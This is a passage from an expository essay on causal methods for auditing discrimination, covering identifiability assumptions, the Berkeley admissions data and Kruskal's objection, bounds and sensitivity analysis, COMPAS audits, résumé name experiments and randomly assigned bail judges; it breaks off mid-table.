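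No pattern in the data establishes the absence of unresolved discrimination in the same way. If A and X are independent given E, a history in which the test came first can produce the records, as it did for the employer. If A and X are independent overall but not given E, a direct influence of A on X may cancel A's influence through E, or average out across people with different values of E. If both independences hold, an influence like the one in the coin-tossing admissions office is still possible. Every finding of no unresolved discrimination from observational data therefore depends on assuming that there are no such hidden influences, whereas a finding of unresolved discrimination sometimes does not.

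In the employer's near-coincidence example, 70% of the group 0 members who passed the test completed the course, instead of two thirds. An auditor who knew that joint distribution exactly could prove unresolved discrimination without assuming faithfulness.

The next table compares what can be concluded from three sets of records under different assumptions. Every row is also based on the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

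| Assumption | Employer's records | The same with the 70% figure | Religion and volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded causes A | undecided | unresolved discrimination | does not apply |
| Faithfulness | no unresolved discrimination | undecided | undecided |
| Both | no unresolved discrimination | unresolved discrimination | does not apply |
| Known time order | none if the course came first, otherwise unresolved discrimination | unresolved discrimination | unresolved discrimination only if the religion came first |

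A known time order decides all three cases, and it is also the assumption that outsiders can most easily check.

### Assumptions about the form of the equations

Where dates are missing and A may have causes, some researchers infer the direction of causation from the shape of the data. For example, let C be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let D = C + N, where the noise N is independent of C and is also −1 or 1 with equal probability. D is then −2, 0 or 2. In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction of C from D is D/2. The remainder, C − D/2, is 0 when D is −2 or 2, and −1 or 1 when D is 0. It depends on D, so it cannot be independent noise. If we assume that effects are linear and noise is independent, C must be the cause.

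This is the idea behind linear non-Gaussian models, which extend it to any number of variables. The approach fails when all the variables are normally distributed, because the remainder is then independent in both directions. Additive-noise models let the effect be any function of the causes plus independent noise. If the function is curved, the direction is usually identifiable even with normal noise. Linear non-Gaussian models also don't need the faithfulness assumption. Even if two paths cancel and make a correlation zero, the non-Gaussian noise still makes the true graph identifiable.

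Assuming additive, independent noise would even decide between the two worlds of the original proof. In World I, wealth has a longer tail towards low values in group 1 and towards high values in group −1, so the noise is not independent of A. In World II, the driving record is Y plus independent noise, and X1 is an exact sum. An auditor who required additive noise in every continuous variable would therefore pick World II. I would not trust that conclusion, since there is no economic reason for wealth to have the same spread and shape in every group. The usual additive-noise models also do not apply to yes-or-no variables, such as passing a test or completing a course.

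### Methods for partly known graphs

A partly known graph has arrows where the data and background knowledge fix a direction, and leaves the other links undirected. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* that adding a predictor to such a graph, with an arrow from every feature, produces another valid partly known graph. Researchers therefore need to learn only the graph of the features. The paper's method then trains a predictor with a penalty for differences between the distributions of its predictions under interventions that set A to different values and hold any resolving variables fixed.

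Learning a graph of many variables takes many independence tests, each of which can give a wrong result. Chikahara reduces the number of tests by sorting the variables into clusters and learning only the links between clusters. The directions of some links remain unknown, so there are several candidate sets of variables to hold constant when isolating the effect of A. The method computes the unfairness for each candidate set and penalises the highest value. It assumes no hidden common causes, faithfulness between clusters, and a grouping that creates no cycles.

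In simulations with 45 variables in 15 clusters and linear effects, average unfairness was 0.020 for the new method, 0.040 for the 2024 method of Zuo and colleagues, and 0.081 for an unconstrained model. Unfairness here is a distance between the distributions of predictions under different interventions on A, so zero means no difference. The prediction error was 0.67 for both constrained methods and 0.55 without constraints. Results varied a good deal over the 20 simulated data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.036 for the new method, so its lead is not large.

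On German credit records, unfairness fell from 0.173 to 0.065 while accuracy hardly changed. On the Adult data, a standard collection of American census records, unfairness fell from 0.030 to 0.014, but accuracy dropped more. The true equations behind real records are unknown, so Chikahara measured unfairness in both datasets with causal graphs from earlier papers, and the figures are only as reliable as those graphs.

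Clustering can also hide whether discrimination is unresolved. If an analyst put the employer's course and test into one cluster, the graph would show an arrow from A to the cluster but not whether A's influence on the test passes through the course. Resolving variables must therefore have their own clusters.

Valério and colleagues audit existing classifiers instead of training new ones. They draw 100 random resamples of the data, run a graph-learning algorithm on each one, with constraints that the auditor sets, and list all the directed graphs that fit. For every graph, they estimate linear equations, compute what each person's features would have been with a different protected attribute, and count how many of the classifier's decisions change. They then report the average and range of this count across the graphs.

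They applied this to COMPAS, court records from Broward County, Florida, covering 6,150 defendants who identified as African-American or Caucasian. Three classifiers used age, sex, the current charge and earlier offences, but not race, to predict reoffending within two years. The constraints allowed race, age and sex to influence the other variables, but no variable could influence them, which left 352 graphs.

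| Classifier | Predictions of no reoffending that change if a Caucasian defendant becomes African-American | Predictions of reoffending that change if an African-American defendant becomes Caucasian |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |

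(The paper's summary of these results describes race, age and sex as variables that cannot be causes. That must be a slip, because the classifiers do not read race, and changing it could then not have altered any prediction.)

The ranges in brackets are narrow, but they measure only how much the estimates vary across the 352 graphs. All the estimates assume linear equations and no hidden common causes, so an error in either assumption would shift them together. The figures also cover every effect of race, including any that runs through earlier convictions. Someone who accepted earlier convictions as a resolving variable would need a different calculation.

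A simulation in the same paper shows that the result depends heavily on the constraints. With no constraints, a logistic regression changed 20.5% of its negative predictions when A went from 0 to 1, with a range from 0 to 60%. Once the auditor specified that A came before the two features, the figure was 57.9%, with a range from 50% to 67%. When the constraints instead forbade an arrow from A to one of those features, the figure was 0.4%. A mistaken constraint can evidently lead an auditor to conclude with confidence that a model does not discriminate.

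### When graphs are wrong or in dispute

Experts disagree about causal graphs, and algorithms that learn these graphs from data make mistakes. Critics can therefore object that causal assumptions replace a dispute about discrimination with a dispute about which graph is correct.

The evidence for the second complaint is strong. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared four algorithms with a benchmark graph for heart failure that links 27 of 78 pairs of variables. Each algorithm found between 6 and 10 of those links, and between 64% and 86% of the links it reported were in the benchmark. *Causal Humility* describes three algorithms applied to the same Adult data. One found several directed paths from sex to income, another found a direct path from sex but none from race, and the third found no fully directed path from race, sex or age.

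A nearly correct causal graph can still lead to the wrong conclusion about discrimination. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) examines a path from sex through brain volume to a cognitive test score. Its method, which asks language models to propose graphs, always found the link from brain volume to the score. But the link from sex to brain volume appeared in only one of fifteen candidate graphs and in none of the final ones. The usual measure of accuracy counts this as one missing link out of nineteen, yet the omission removed the entire effect of sex. None of the older algorithms in the comparison reliably recovered the path either.

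Background knowledge can help identify causal paths. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) tested methods that draw on a language model's knowledge. It used artificial data modelled on Adult, so the correct paths were known. The proposed method found the direct paths from sex and race to income and correctly left out one from age, which two other language-model methods included. In simulations by Zuo and colleagues (2022), with ten variables and 1,000 records, a predictor that used only non-descendants of A had an average unfairness of zero when they derived the partly known graph from the true one. Learning the graph from the data did not guarantee fairness, but it gave a lower average unfairness (0.079) than merely leaving out A (0.203).

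These errors weaken findings of no discrimination more than findings of discrimination. In the heart-failure comparison, the algorithms missed most of the true links, so the absence of a path from a learned graph is very weak evidence that no influence exists. A path that does appear is stronger evidence, but far from proof. If each reported link is correct three times in four and the errors are independent, a three-link path is entirely correct only 42% of the time.

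Experts can disagree about the causal graph as long as they agree on whether the predictor discriminates. The auditor can trace the paths in every graph that somebody seriously defends. If all the graphs give the same answer, the disagreement doesn't affect the case. If they differ, comparing them shows which arrow the answer depends on, and the auditor may be able to settle that by looking up a fact, such as whether applicants took the test before the course. Kilbertus and colleagues see this as a merit of the causal approach, since it gives people a reason to examine the data and state their assumptions alongside their conclusions.

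Sometimes the defensible graphs will still support different conclusions after everyone has examined them. *Causal Humility* argues that "unresolved" should count as a legitimate finding in such cases, provided the auditor explains what is uncertain, why it matters, and what further evidence could reduce the uncertainty. It proposes attaching a short document to each fairness claim that records the graphs considered, the known omissions, and whether the claim holds in all of the graphs. An institution may still have to act before anyone resolves the question, and if the possible harm is serious, the uncertainty can be a reason for precaution. The institution should not restate "we found no path from race under these assumptions" as "race has no influence".

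Much of the remaining doubt comes from hidden common causes. *Causal Humility* compares three algorithms, and only one of them allows for such causes. It is also the only one that found no fully directed path from race, sex or age.

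## Hidden common causes: what the data can still refute or bound

A well-known dispute about statistics and discrimination concerns a possible hidden common cause. For the autumn of 1973, graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that 277 more women would have been admitted if men and women had been admitted at the same rate. A shortfall that large was very unlikely to be due to chance.

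They then looked for the departments responsible and found hardly any. Sixteen of the 101 departments had no female applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a combined shortfall of 26, and six admitted significantly fewer men, a combined shortfall of 64. The campus-wide gap arose because men and women applied to different departments, and those that attracted women tended to be harder to get into. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering.

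Bickel and colleagues therefore multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there. The university had admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than the 1,433 this calculation predicted. In the four previous years, the difference ranged from 4 fewer women to 25 more, which chance could easily explain. They concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole" and that the gap arose earlier, when upbringing and schooling steered women towards crowded fields. A campus-wide total can conceal opposite biases, as they showed with two invented departments. If one admitted 50 women too few and the other 50 too many, the differences would cancel out in the total.

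Most later discussions use only the six largest departments. The percentages below come from Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, and the counts come from a University of Toronto handout, *Logistic Reggression on the Berkrley Graduate Admissions Data* [sic]. The departments have numbers here instead of the usual letters A to F because A already denotes the protected attribute.

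| Department | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) |
| 2 | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| 3 | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) |
| 4 | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) |
| 5 | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) |
| 6 | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) |

(Some reprints give 520 men for department 2, but 353 admitted and 207 rejected make 560.) The overall gap is 14 percentage points, yet four of the six departments admitted a larger share of women than of men. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if equal numbers of men and women had applied to each department and the admission rates had stayed the same, the six departments would have admitted 39% of the men and 43% of the women.

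### Kruskal's objection

Let A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men, let D be the department, and let R = 1 if the department admits the applicant. The definitions apply to these human decisions just as they do to a computed score. Bickel and colleagues in effect concluded that sex influences admission only along the path A → D → R. If we accept the choice of department as a resolving variable, their conclusion implies that there is no unresolved discrimination.

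The statistician William Kruskal objected to this reasoning in an exchange with Bickel that appeared in a 1977 book. He pointed out that something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both which department people choose and whether they get in. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts this objection and adds the example of technical skill, which draws people to certain departments and also helps them get in.

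With such a variable U, the graph contains the path A → D ← U → R. D is a collider on this path, so sex and U are usually correlated within a department even if they are unrelated among all applicants. Comparing men and women in the same department then mixes the direct influence of sex with that of U.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university with two departments, engineering and English. Half of each sex is well prepared in mathematics, but nobody records this. 80% of the men apply to engineering, whatever their preparation, as do 80% of the well-prepared women but only 20% of the other women. The engineering department discriminates by holding well-prepared women to a higher standard than well-prepared men.

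| Applicants to engineering | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 320 of 400 (80%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Others | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 480 of 800 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

English admits 30% of its applicants, regardless of sex or preparation. The university therefore admits 54% of men and 45% of women overall, and the gap disappears when we compare applicants within departments. An auditor who followed the Berkeley analysis would clear engineering, although it turned away 60 women whom it would have admitted if they had been men.

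The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. If engineering stopped discriminating, it would admit 72% of its female applicants and 60% of its male applicants, and an auditor might accuse it of favouring women. If instead only men applied selectively, a fair department would seem to discriminate against women.

Without hidden common causes, a dependence on sex both overall and within departments implies a direct influence, as stated earlier. The fair version shows that this inference fails when there are hidden common causes. In that version, the university would admit 54% of men and 51% of women, and the rates within engineering would also differ, but sex would have no direct influence. Knowing the order of events doesn't help, since an applicant's sex clearly comes first, the choice of department second and the decision last.

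Bickel and colleagues had ruled out such cases by assuming that men and women who apply in the same field are equally qualified. The invented engineering department violates this assumption, because 80% of its female applicants and 50% of its male applicants are well prepared. The researchers conceded that the assumption was "clearly false in its most extensive sense", since women had often had less preparation in mathematics. They kept it because, without it, different qualifications could explain any difference in admission rates.

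### A test that allows for hidden causes

Bhadane and colleagues asked what the Berkeley records can establish if a variable like U may exist. They assumed the undisputed order of events. They also assumed that no hidden cause links sex with either the choice of department or the decision, and that selection of the records does not distort these relations. They allowed U to have any number of values and to affect D and R in any way.

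If sex has no direct influence on admission, these assumptions make it an instrumental variable. This is a variable that can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, here the department, and shares no hidden cause with either. Economists and medical researchers use such variables to estimate the intermediate variable's effect on the outcome. Judea Pearl showed in 1995 that an instrumental variable also leaves a trace in the joint distribution. For every department d,

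max P(D = d, R = 1 | A = a) + max P(D = d, R = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1,

where each maximum is the larger of the values for a = 0 and a = 1. The first term compares the share of all men who applied to department d and got in with the corresponding share of all women. The second term does the same for people who applied there and were turned down.

To prove this, let q be the share of all applicants whom department d would admit if everybody applied there. If sex has no direct influence on admission and shares no hidden cause with it, q is the same for men and women. Men who applied to d and got in are some of the men whom d would admit, so their share of all men is at most q. The same is true of women, so the first term is at most q. By the same argument, the second term is at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1.

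To compute the sums for Berkeley, we divide each count by the total for that sex, 2,691 men or 1,835 women.

| Department | Men admitted | Men rejected | Women admitted | Women rejected | Sum of the larger shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.116 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.213 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.104 | 0.071 | 0.133 | 0.204 |
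| 5 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.163 | 0.214 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.013 | 0.173 | 0.186 |

The largest sum is 0.32, far below the limit of 1. To allow for the finite number of applicants, Bhadane and colleagues also drew a million joint distributions from the range that the counts make plausible, and none violated the inequalities. They got the same result when they changed their initial assumptions about which distributions were likely, and when they used a second statistical test.

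Passing this test is no evidence that Berkeley was fair. Suppose the same people had applied to the same departments, and every department had admitted all of its men and rejected all of its women. The largest sum would have been 0.44, in department 3, and Berkeley would still have passed. Even those records could be explained without any direct influence of sex on admission. Each applicant would have chosen a different department had they been the other sex, and U would have led every man to a department that would admit him and every woman to one that would reject her. This explanation is extremely implausible, but the three recorded variables do not rule it out.

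A violation is possible only if a single department attracts a large share of applicants. Suppose 90% of each sex apply to one department, which admits 80% of its male and 30% of its female applicants. Men admitted there make up 0.72 of all male applicants, and women rejected there make up 0.63 of all female applicants. The sum is 1.35, which exceeds 1, so no hidden cause of department choice and admission could explain the difference in rates. With only one department, the test just checks whether men and women have equal admission rates. The test becomes weaker as applicants spread over more departments.

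Bhadane and colleagues proved that the inequalities are sharp when there are two sexes, two possible decisions and any finite number of departments. Any joint distribution that satisfies them could have come from a model in which sex has no direct influence on admission, so no other test of the same three variables could rule out such a model in more cases. Earlier work had proved sharpness only for two departments.

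They also considered three definitions of a fair decision. Under the first, the graph has no arrow from A to R. Under the second, intervening on sex while holding the department fixed does not change the admission rate. Under the third, such an intervention does not change any individual's decision. The second is weaker than the other two because effects on different people can cancel, as with the admissions coin. But all three allow the same joint distributions, so the inequalities test them all at once.

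Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley admissions is "undecidable" from the available data. They reach the same conclusion about cum laude awards among 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women received one. The gap remained within academic fields, so an auditor who assumed no hidden common causes would have found discrimination. If the auditor allows for a hidden cause that affects both the choice of field and the award, the records pass the test. Here too, the records could hardly have failed, because the awards were so rare that a violation would have required more than 93% of the women to graduate in the same field without one.

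Even a violation would show only that at least one assumption is false. That would not by itself prove discrimination, because the false assumption might be that no hidden cause links sex with admission. For instance, the six-department data might omit people in a way that creates such a link. Bhadane and colleagues note that allowing for such a link adds possible explanations, so it cannot turn "undecidable" into a finding of fairness or unfairness.

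### Bounds on the direct effect

When the data cannot fix the size of an effect, they may still limit it. Partial identification means finding the range of values that a causal quantity takes across all models that fit the data and the stated assumptions. For Berkeley, a natural quantity is the difference in admission rates if everyone had to apply to department d:

P(R = 1 | do(A = 1), do(D = d)) − P(R = 1 | do(A = 0), do(D = d)).

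Statisticians call this the controlled direct effect. Its range depends on the lowest and highest admission rates that women and men could have if everyone applied to d. Women who actually applied to d and got in would still get in, and those who applied and were turned down would still be turned down. We don't know what would happen to the other women, so they might all get in or all be turned down. In department 3, the admission rate for women would therefore be between 0.110 and 1 − 0.213 = 0.787. For men, the limits are 0.045 and 1 − 0.076 = 0.924.

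The difference between women and men could be anything from −0.81 to 0.74. Department 3 has the narrowest range of the six, but even there, where the observed difference was 3 percentage points, the true direct effect could be very large in either direction. The inequalities in the previous test hold for a department exactly when its range includes zero, so the bounds refute fairness only when the test does. When the inequalities are violated, the bounds also give a minimum size for the direct effect. In the example where 90% of each sex apply to one department, the direct effect disadvantages women by at least 35 percentage points.

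The same method applies to the features that a scoring program reads. In the employer's case, the program reads only the aptitude test, and the training course is the resolving variable. Suppose the course came before the test and unrecorded diligence might affect both.

In group 1, 72% completed the course and passed the test, and 8% completed it and failed. In group 0, the figures were 36% and 4%. If everyone completed the course, the pass rate would be between 72% and 92% in group 1 and between 36% and 96% in group 0. The difference between group 1 and group 0 would therefore lie between −24 and 56 percentage points. If there were no hidden common causes, the equal pass rates among people who completed the course, 90% in both groups, would imply a difference of zero.

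If a range excludes zero, A influences the decision or the feature by some route other than the resolving variable. This is unresolved discrimination, unless the influence passes through an unrecorded variable that people would also accept. If a range includes zero, the question remains open. Even a range containing only zero would not rule out unresolved discrimination, because influences on different people can cancel out.

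### Partial identification of the COMPAS risk score

Ranges are hard to derive by hand for larger graphs. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, propose a method that works for any recorded variables with finitely many values. It first uses an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes to find which graphs fit the data, then discards those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it randomly draws many models consistent with the data and computes the causal quantity in each.

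Rho and colleagues proved that a hidden variable with a limited number of values can always reproduce both the joint distribution and the quantity of interest, so the method works even if the real variable could have infinitely many. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough. They tested the method on 50,000 simulated records, and its intervals contained the true value of each effect.

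They then applied it to the COMPAS court records, this time to examine the COMPAS score itself, which rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They counted scores above 5 as high, and used each defendant's race, sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences. Their method splits the gap between two groups into three parts:

- **The direct effect** is the influence of A on the score that bypasses the recorded mediators.
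- **The indirect effect** is the influence that passes through the mediators, here the charge and earlier offences.
- **The spurious effect** is the part that comes from causes shared by A and the score, and not from any influence of A.

African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score. In the graph that Rho and colleagues settled on, no directed path leads from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero. They estimated the spurious effect to be between 23.5 and 27.7 points.

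This narrow interval reflects random variation in the estimates, not uncertainty about how hidden causes work. If no directed path leads from race to the score, changing race cannot change anyone's score, so the spurious effect equals the observed gap by definition. The finding that race has no influence comes entirely from the graph, and Rho and colleagues acknowledge that a different algorithm could have produced a different graph.

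Their main example of a hidden variable, the postcode where a defendant lives, may not lie on a spurious path, as they suggest it might. They argue that it would be unfair for the algorithm to infer postcodes and use them against African-American defendants. Where people live does not cause their race. If race influences where people live, postcode is a mediator, and the graph should contain the directed path from race through postcode to the score. The score would then exhibit unresolved discrimination unless people accepted postcode as a resolving variable.

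The results for sex and age were less precise. The graph contains no direct path from sex to the score, and the interval for the indirect effect of being male ran from −5.8 to 17.4 percentage points. The direct effect of being over 30 was between −23.5 and 0.1 points in one calculation. In another, which averaged over a different set of people, it was between −0.4 and 9.8 points, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

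Each of these intervals contains 95% of the models that the method drew, so unlike the Berkeley bounds, it does not cover the worst case. How often the method draws a model depends partly on its starting assumptions, and more data do not remove this dependence when the data do not identify the effect. An auditor who wants to know what is possible, not just what is likely under those assumptions, needs the full range. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating it by the lowest and highest values among the draws.

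The quantities in these studies also answer different questions, and only some concern unresolved discrimination.

| Quantity | What a nonzero value implies about unresolved discrimination |
|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | It exists, unless the influence runs through something unrecorded but acceptable |
| Natural direct effect, which leaves each person's department as it was and averages over departments | The same |
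| Indirect effect | It exists if the effect runs through variables that are not resolving |
| Total effect of A | It exists if no variable is resolving; otherwise the effect may be acceptable |
| Spurious effect | Nothing, because no influence of A is involved |

The natural direct effect is a weaker basis for a test than the controlled direct effect, because one department's bias against women can cancel another's bias against men. Bhadane and colleagues found that requiring a natural direct effect of zero excludes fewer joint distributions than requiring a controlled direct effect of zero. Counterfactual fairness is closest to the total effect, but it applies to people with particular recorded features.

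### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Worst-case bounds give plausible and implausible hidden causes equal weight. Sensitivity analysis instead calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The auditor can then consider whether a cause that strong is likely to exist.

Researchers have developed such analyses for fairness, but not all of them address Kruskal's objection. According to Bhadane and colleagues, Kilbertus and others (2020) examined how unrecorded common causes affect counterfactual fairness, under restrictive assumptions about the form of the equations. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2024) analysed prediction models with hidden causes that affect the protected attribute itself, whereas the suspected hidden cause at Berkeley affects the department and the decision but not the applicant's sex.

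A simple calculation shows what such an analysis involves. Suppose again that the only hidden cause is whether an applicant is well prepared. For a given department, let δ be the amount by which good preparation raises a man's chance of admission. Let γ be the share of female applicants who are well prepared minus the share of male applicants who are. If the department treated women like equally prepared men, their admission rates would differ by δ·γ. If it also lowers women's chances by an average of π because of their sex, then

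women's admission rate − men's admission rate = δ·γ − π.

In the invented engineering department, δ is 0.4 and γ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so better preparation gives women an advantage of 0.12. Discrimination denies a place to 60 of the 500 female applicants, which is also 0.12, so the two effects cancel and the observed difference is zero.

The next table applies the formula to the six Berkeley departments, assuming good preparation raises the chance of admission by 40 percentage points in every department. It gives the γ required if there was no discrimination and the γ required if discrimination lowered women's chances by 5 points on average. All figures are in percentage points. A negative γ means good preparation is more common among men.

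| Department | Observed difference, women minus men | γ with no discrimination | γ with a 5-point penalty for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 51 | 63 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| 3 | −3 | −7 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 5 | −4 | −10 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

Department 1 could have penalised women by 5 points only if good preparation was 63 points more common among its female applicants. That difference is large, though perhaps not impossible in a department where men outnumbered women by almost eight to one. In departments 3 and 5, a difference of a few points would conceal the same penalty, and a small difference in the other direction would explain women's lower admission rates without any discrimination. The records therefore give little reason to choose between a fair process and a modest penalty there.

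The size of δ matters just as much. If good preparation raised the chance of admission by only 20 points, every γ in the table would double. In department 1, γ would then have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so preparation could not explain women's higher admission rate there. The table also does not account for chance. Department 2 had only 25 female applicants, and according to the University of Toronto handout, only one of the six differences, the one in department 1, is statistically significant.

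An auditor could estimate both δ and γ if someone had recorded how well prepared the applicants were. Bickel and colleagues considered using graduate entrance examination scores and undergraduate grades to check whether male and female applicants were equally qualified, but decided the practical difficulties were too great.

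## Experiments, and whether race or sex can be a cause

Random assignment removes the difficulty that Kruskal raised about Berkeley, because nothing unrecorded can influence both the outcome and a variable set by coin toss. Nobody can assign race or sex this way, so auditors vary an input to a program or a name on an application, or study courts that assign judges to cases more or less at random. None of these methods covers every path from A to R.

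### Changing a program's inputs

An auditor who can run a scoring program can change one input while holding the others fixed and see whether the score R changes. This tests for an arrow from that input to R. Hidden common causes do not matter, because the auditor sets every input. The program uses the input if changing it changes the score for at least one combination of the other inputs, and otherwise ignores it.

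Such a query would distinguish the two programs from the original proof, R\* = X1 and R\* = A + X2, which give the same score on every real record. Changing A from −1 to 1 while keeping X1 and X2 fixed creates a record that could not occur in either world. The second program's score then rises by two points, while the first's stays the same.

The employer's program reads only the aptitude test, so it would pass this query in both histories. Changing A in the program's input does not change anyone's test result, so the query misses the path A → X → R.

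A lawsuit that accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian-American applicants included a query of this kind. The plaintiff's expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, fitted a statistical model to past admissions decisions and then changed only the applicant's race. For one type of Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission, the model predicted a 36% chance if he were white and a 95% chance if he were African-American. Harvard's expert, David Card, answered that the disparity disappeared in a model with different features, including interview performance.

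Arcidiacono tested a model of the admissions office rather than the office itself, so the result depended on which features the model included. If race affected how interviewers rated applicants, including those ratings in the model would hide that influence.

### Changing the name on an application

When people make the decisions, an auditor can randomise a signal of group membership. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, published in 2004, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and a better résumé raised the callback rate more for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. Kilbertus mentions an experiment in India in which teachers gave lower marks to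 exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children.

Randomisation makes the name unrelated to résumé quality, so the difference in callbacks must come from the name or from something employers inferred from it. The experimenters performed do(S = s), where S is the surname, and found that S influenced R.

The compared résumés list the same qualifications by design, so the experiment cannot detect discrimination that works through qualifications. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) describes an example. In 1965, the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone, but it excluded most Black employees and had little to do with how well people worked. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that it was illegal. An experiment that varied only the names on files with identical diplomas would not have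 detected the rule's effect on Black employees.

The fictitious applicants also may not represent each group equally well. Mossé and colleagues point out that a résumé might be typical of people named Greg but very unusual among people named Jamal. The experiment would still show how employers treat two such applicants, but not necessarily how they treat the typical member of each group.

### Removing a proxy's influence from a score

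Kilbertus and colleagues use interventions on proxies to build predictors as well as to test them. They recommend separating A from its proxies because it is hard even to imagine intervening on race or gender, while a name can be changed. Records of A are also often inaccurate.

In their linear example, a proxy depends on A and influences a feature. For the hiring case, let S measure how foreign an applicant's surname sounds, and let X be the rating from previous employers:

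S = αA + N_S

X = γA + βS + N_X

The noise terms average zero and are independent of A and of each other. The score is R = λ_S·S + λ_X·X, and the aim is to choose the weights so that intervening on the surname leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the equation for S with S = s. The rating becomes X = γA + βs + N_X.
2. Substitute this into the score, which gives R = (λ_S + λ_X·β)·s + λ_X·(γA + N_X).
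3. Require that the distribution of R not depend on s. This means λ_S = −λ_X·β.
4. Choose the remaining weight, λ = λ_X, so that R predicts Y as well as possible.

The result is

R = λ(X − βS) = λ(γA + N_X).

The surname no longer affects the program's output, although the program still takes it as an input. A still directly influences the ratings, which is acceptable from the benevolent viewpoint because that path does not run through the proxy.

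Suppose half the applicants are foreign-born, with α = 2, γ = −8, β = −3 and a variance of 1 for N_S. Each unit of foreign sound in a surname lowers the rating X by 3 points, and with λ = 1 the score R = X + 3S adds them back. An auditor who changed only the surname in the program's input would misjudge this score, because that test leaves out the effect the surname has already had on the rating. The score would rise by 3 points per unit, which looks like favouritism towards foreign names. The plain score R = X would pass the same test, even though a foreign surname lowers it by 3 points per unit.

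The program's builder needs to know β, and regressing X on S gives the wrong number. Country of origin influences both variables, so the slope of the regression is

β + γα·Var(A)/Var(S).

Here Var(A) is 0.25 and Var(S) is 2² × 0.25 + 1 = 2, so the slope is −3 − 8 × 2 × 0.25/2 = −5. A builder who trusted this slope would use the score X + 5S, which equals −8A + 2S + N_X. This score rewards foreign surnames with 2 points per unit of S.

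Kilbertus and colleagues show that the simple regression is correct only if A does not influence S or does not influence X directly. If the builder has recorded A and there are no hidden common causes, a regression of X on both S and A also gives β. Where the law or missing records rule that out, a name experiment could provide β. If employers rated identical work under randomly chosen surnames, A would not influence S, so the slope would be β. The guarantee also requires the proxy's influence on X to be linear and additive.

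### Randomly assigned judges

Name experiments are impractical for decisions that officials make face to face, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. But in New York City, a rotating schedule assigns judges to bail hearings, so defendants are matched with judges almost at random. Arnold and colleagues used this to study 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013.

Let A = 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, R = 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and Y = 1 if the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released. Within the same courts and periods, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues asked how much of this gap remained between defendants with the same Y. But nobody observes Y for people who stay in jail, just as a bank never learns whether the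 applicants it refused would have repaid.

Random assignment helps solve this problem. For each judge and group, the records show the share of defendants who were released and then committed misconduct. Dividing this share by the group's average risk, P(Y = 1 | A = a), gives the judge's release rate among defendants with Y = 1. The same method works for Y = 0. Because assignment is random, every judge's defendants within a group have the same average risk. If a judge released everyone in the group, the misconduct rate among those defendants would equal that average risk. No judge released everyone, so Arnold and colleagues estimated the average risk by extrapolating from the most lenient judges.

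In an invented example, a judge sees 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. The judge releases 820 white defendants, 100 of whom then commit misconduct, and 680 Black defendants, 200 of whom do so. The extrapolated average risk is 20% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Would not commit misconduct | 720 of 800 (90%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
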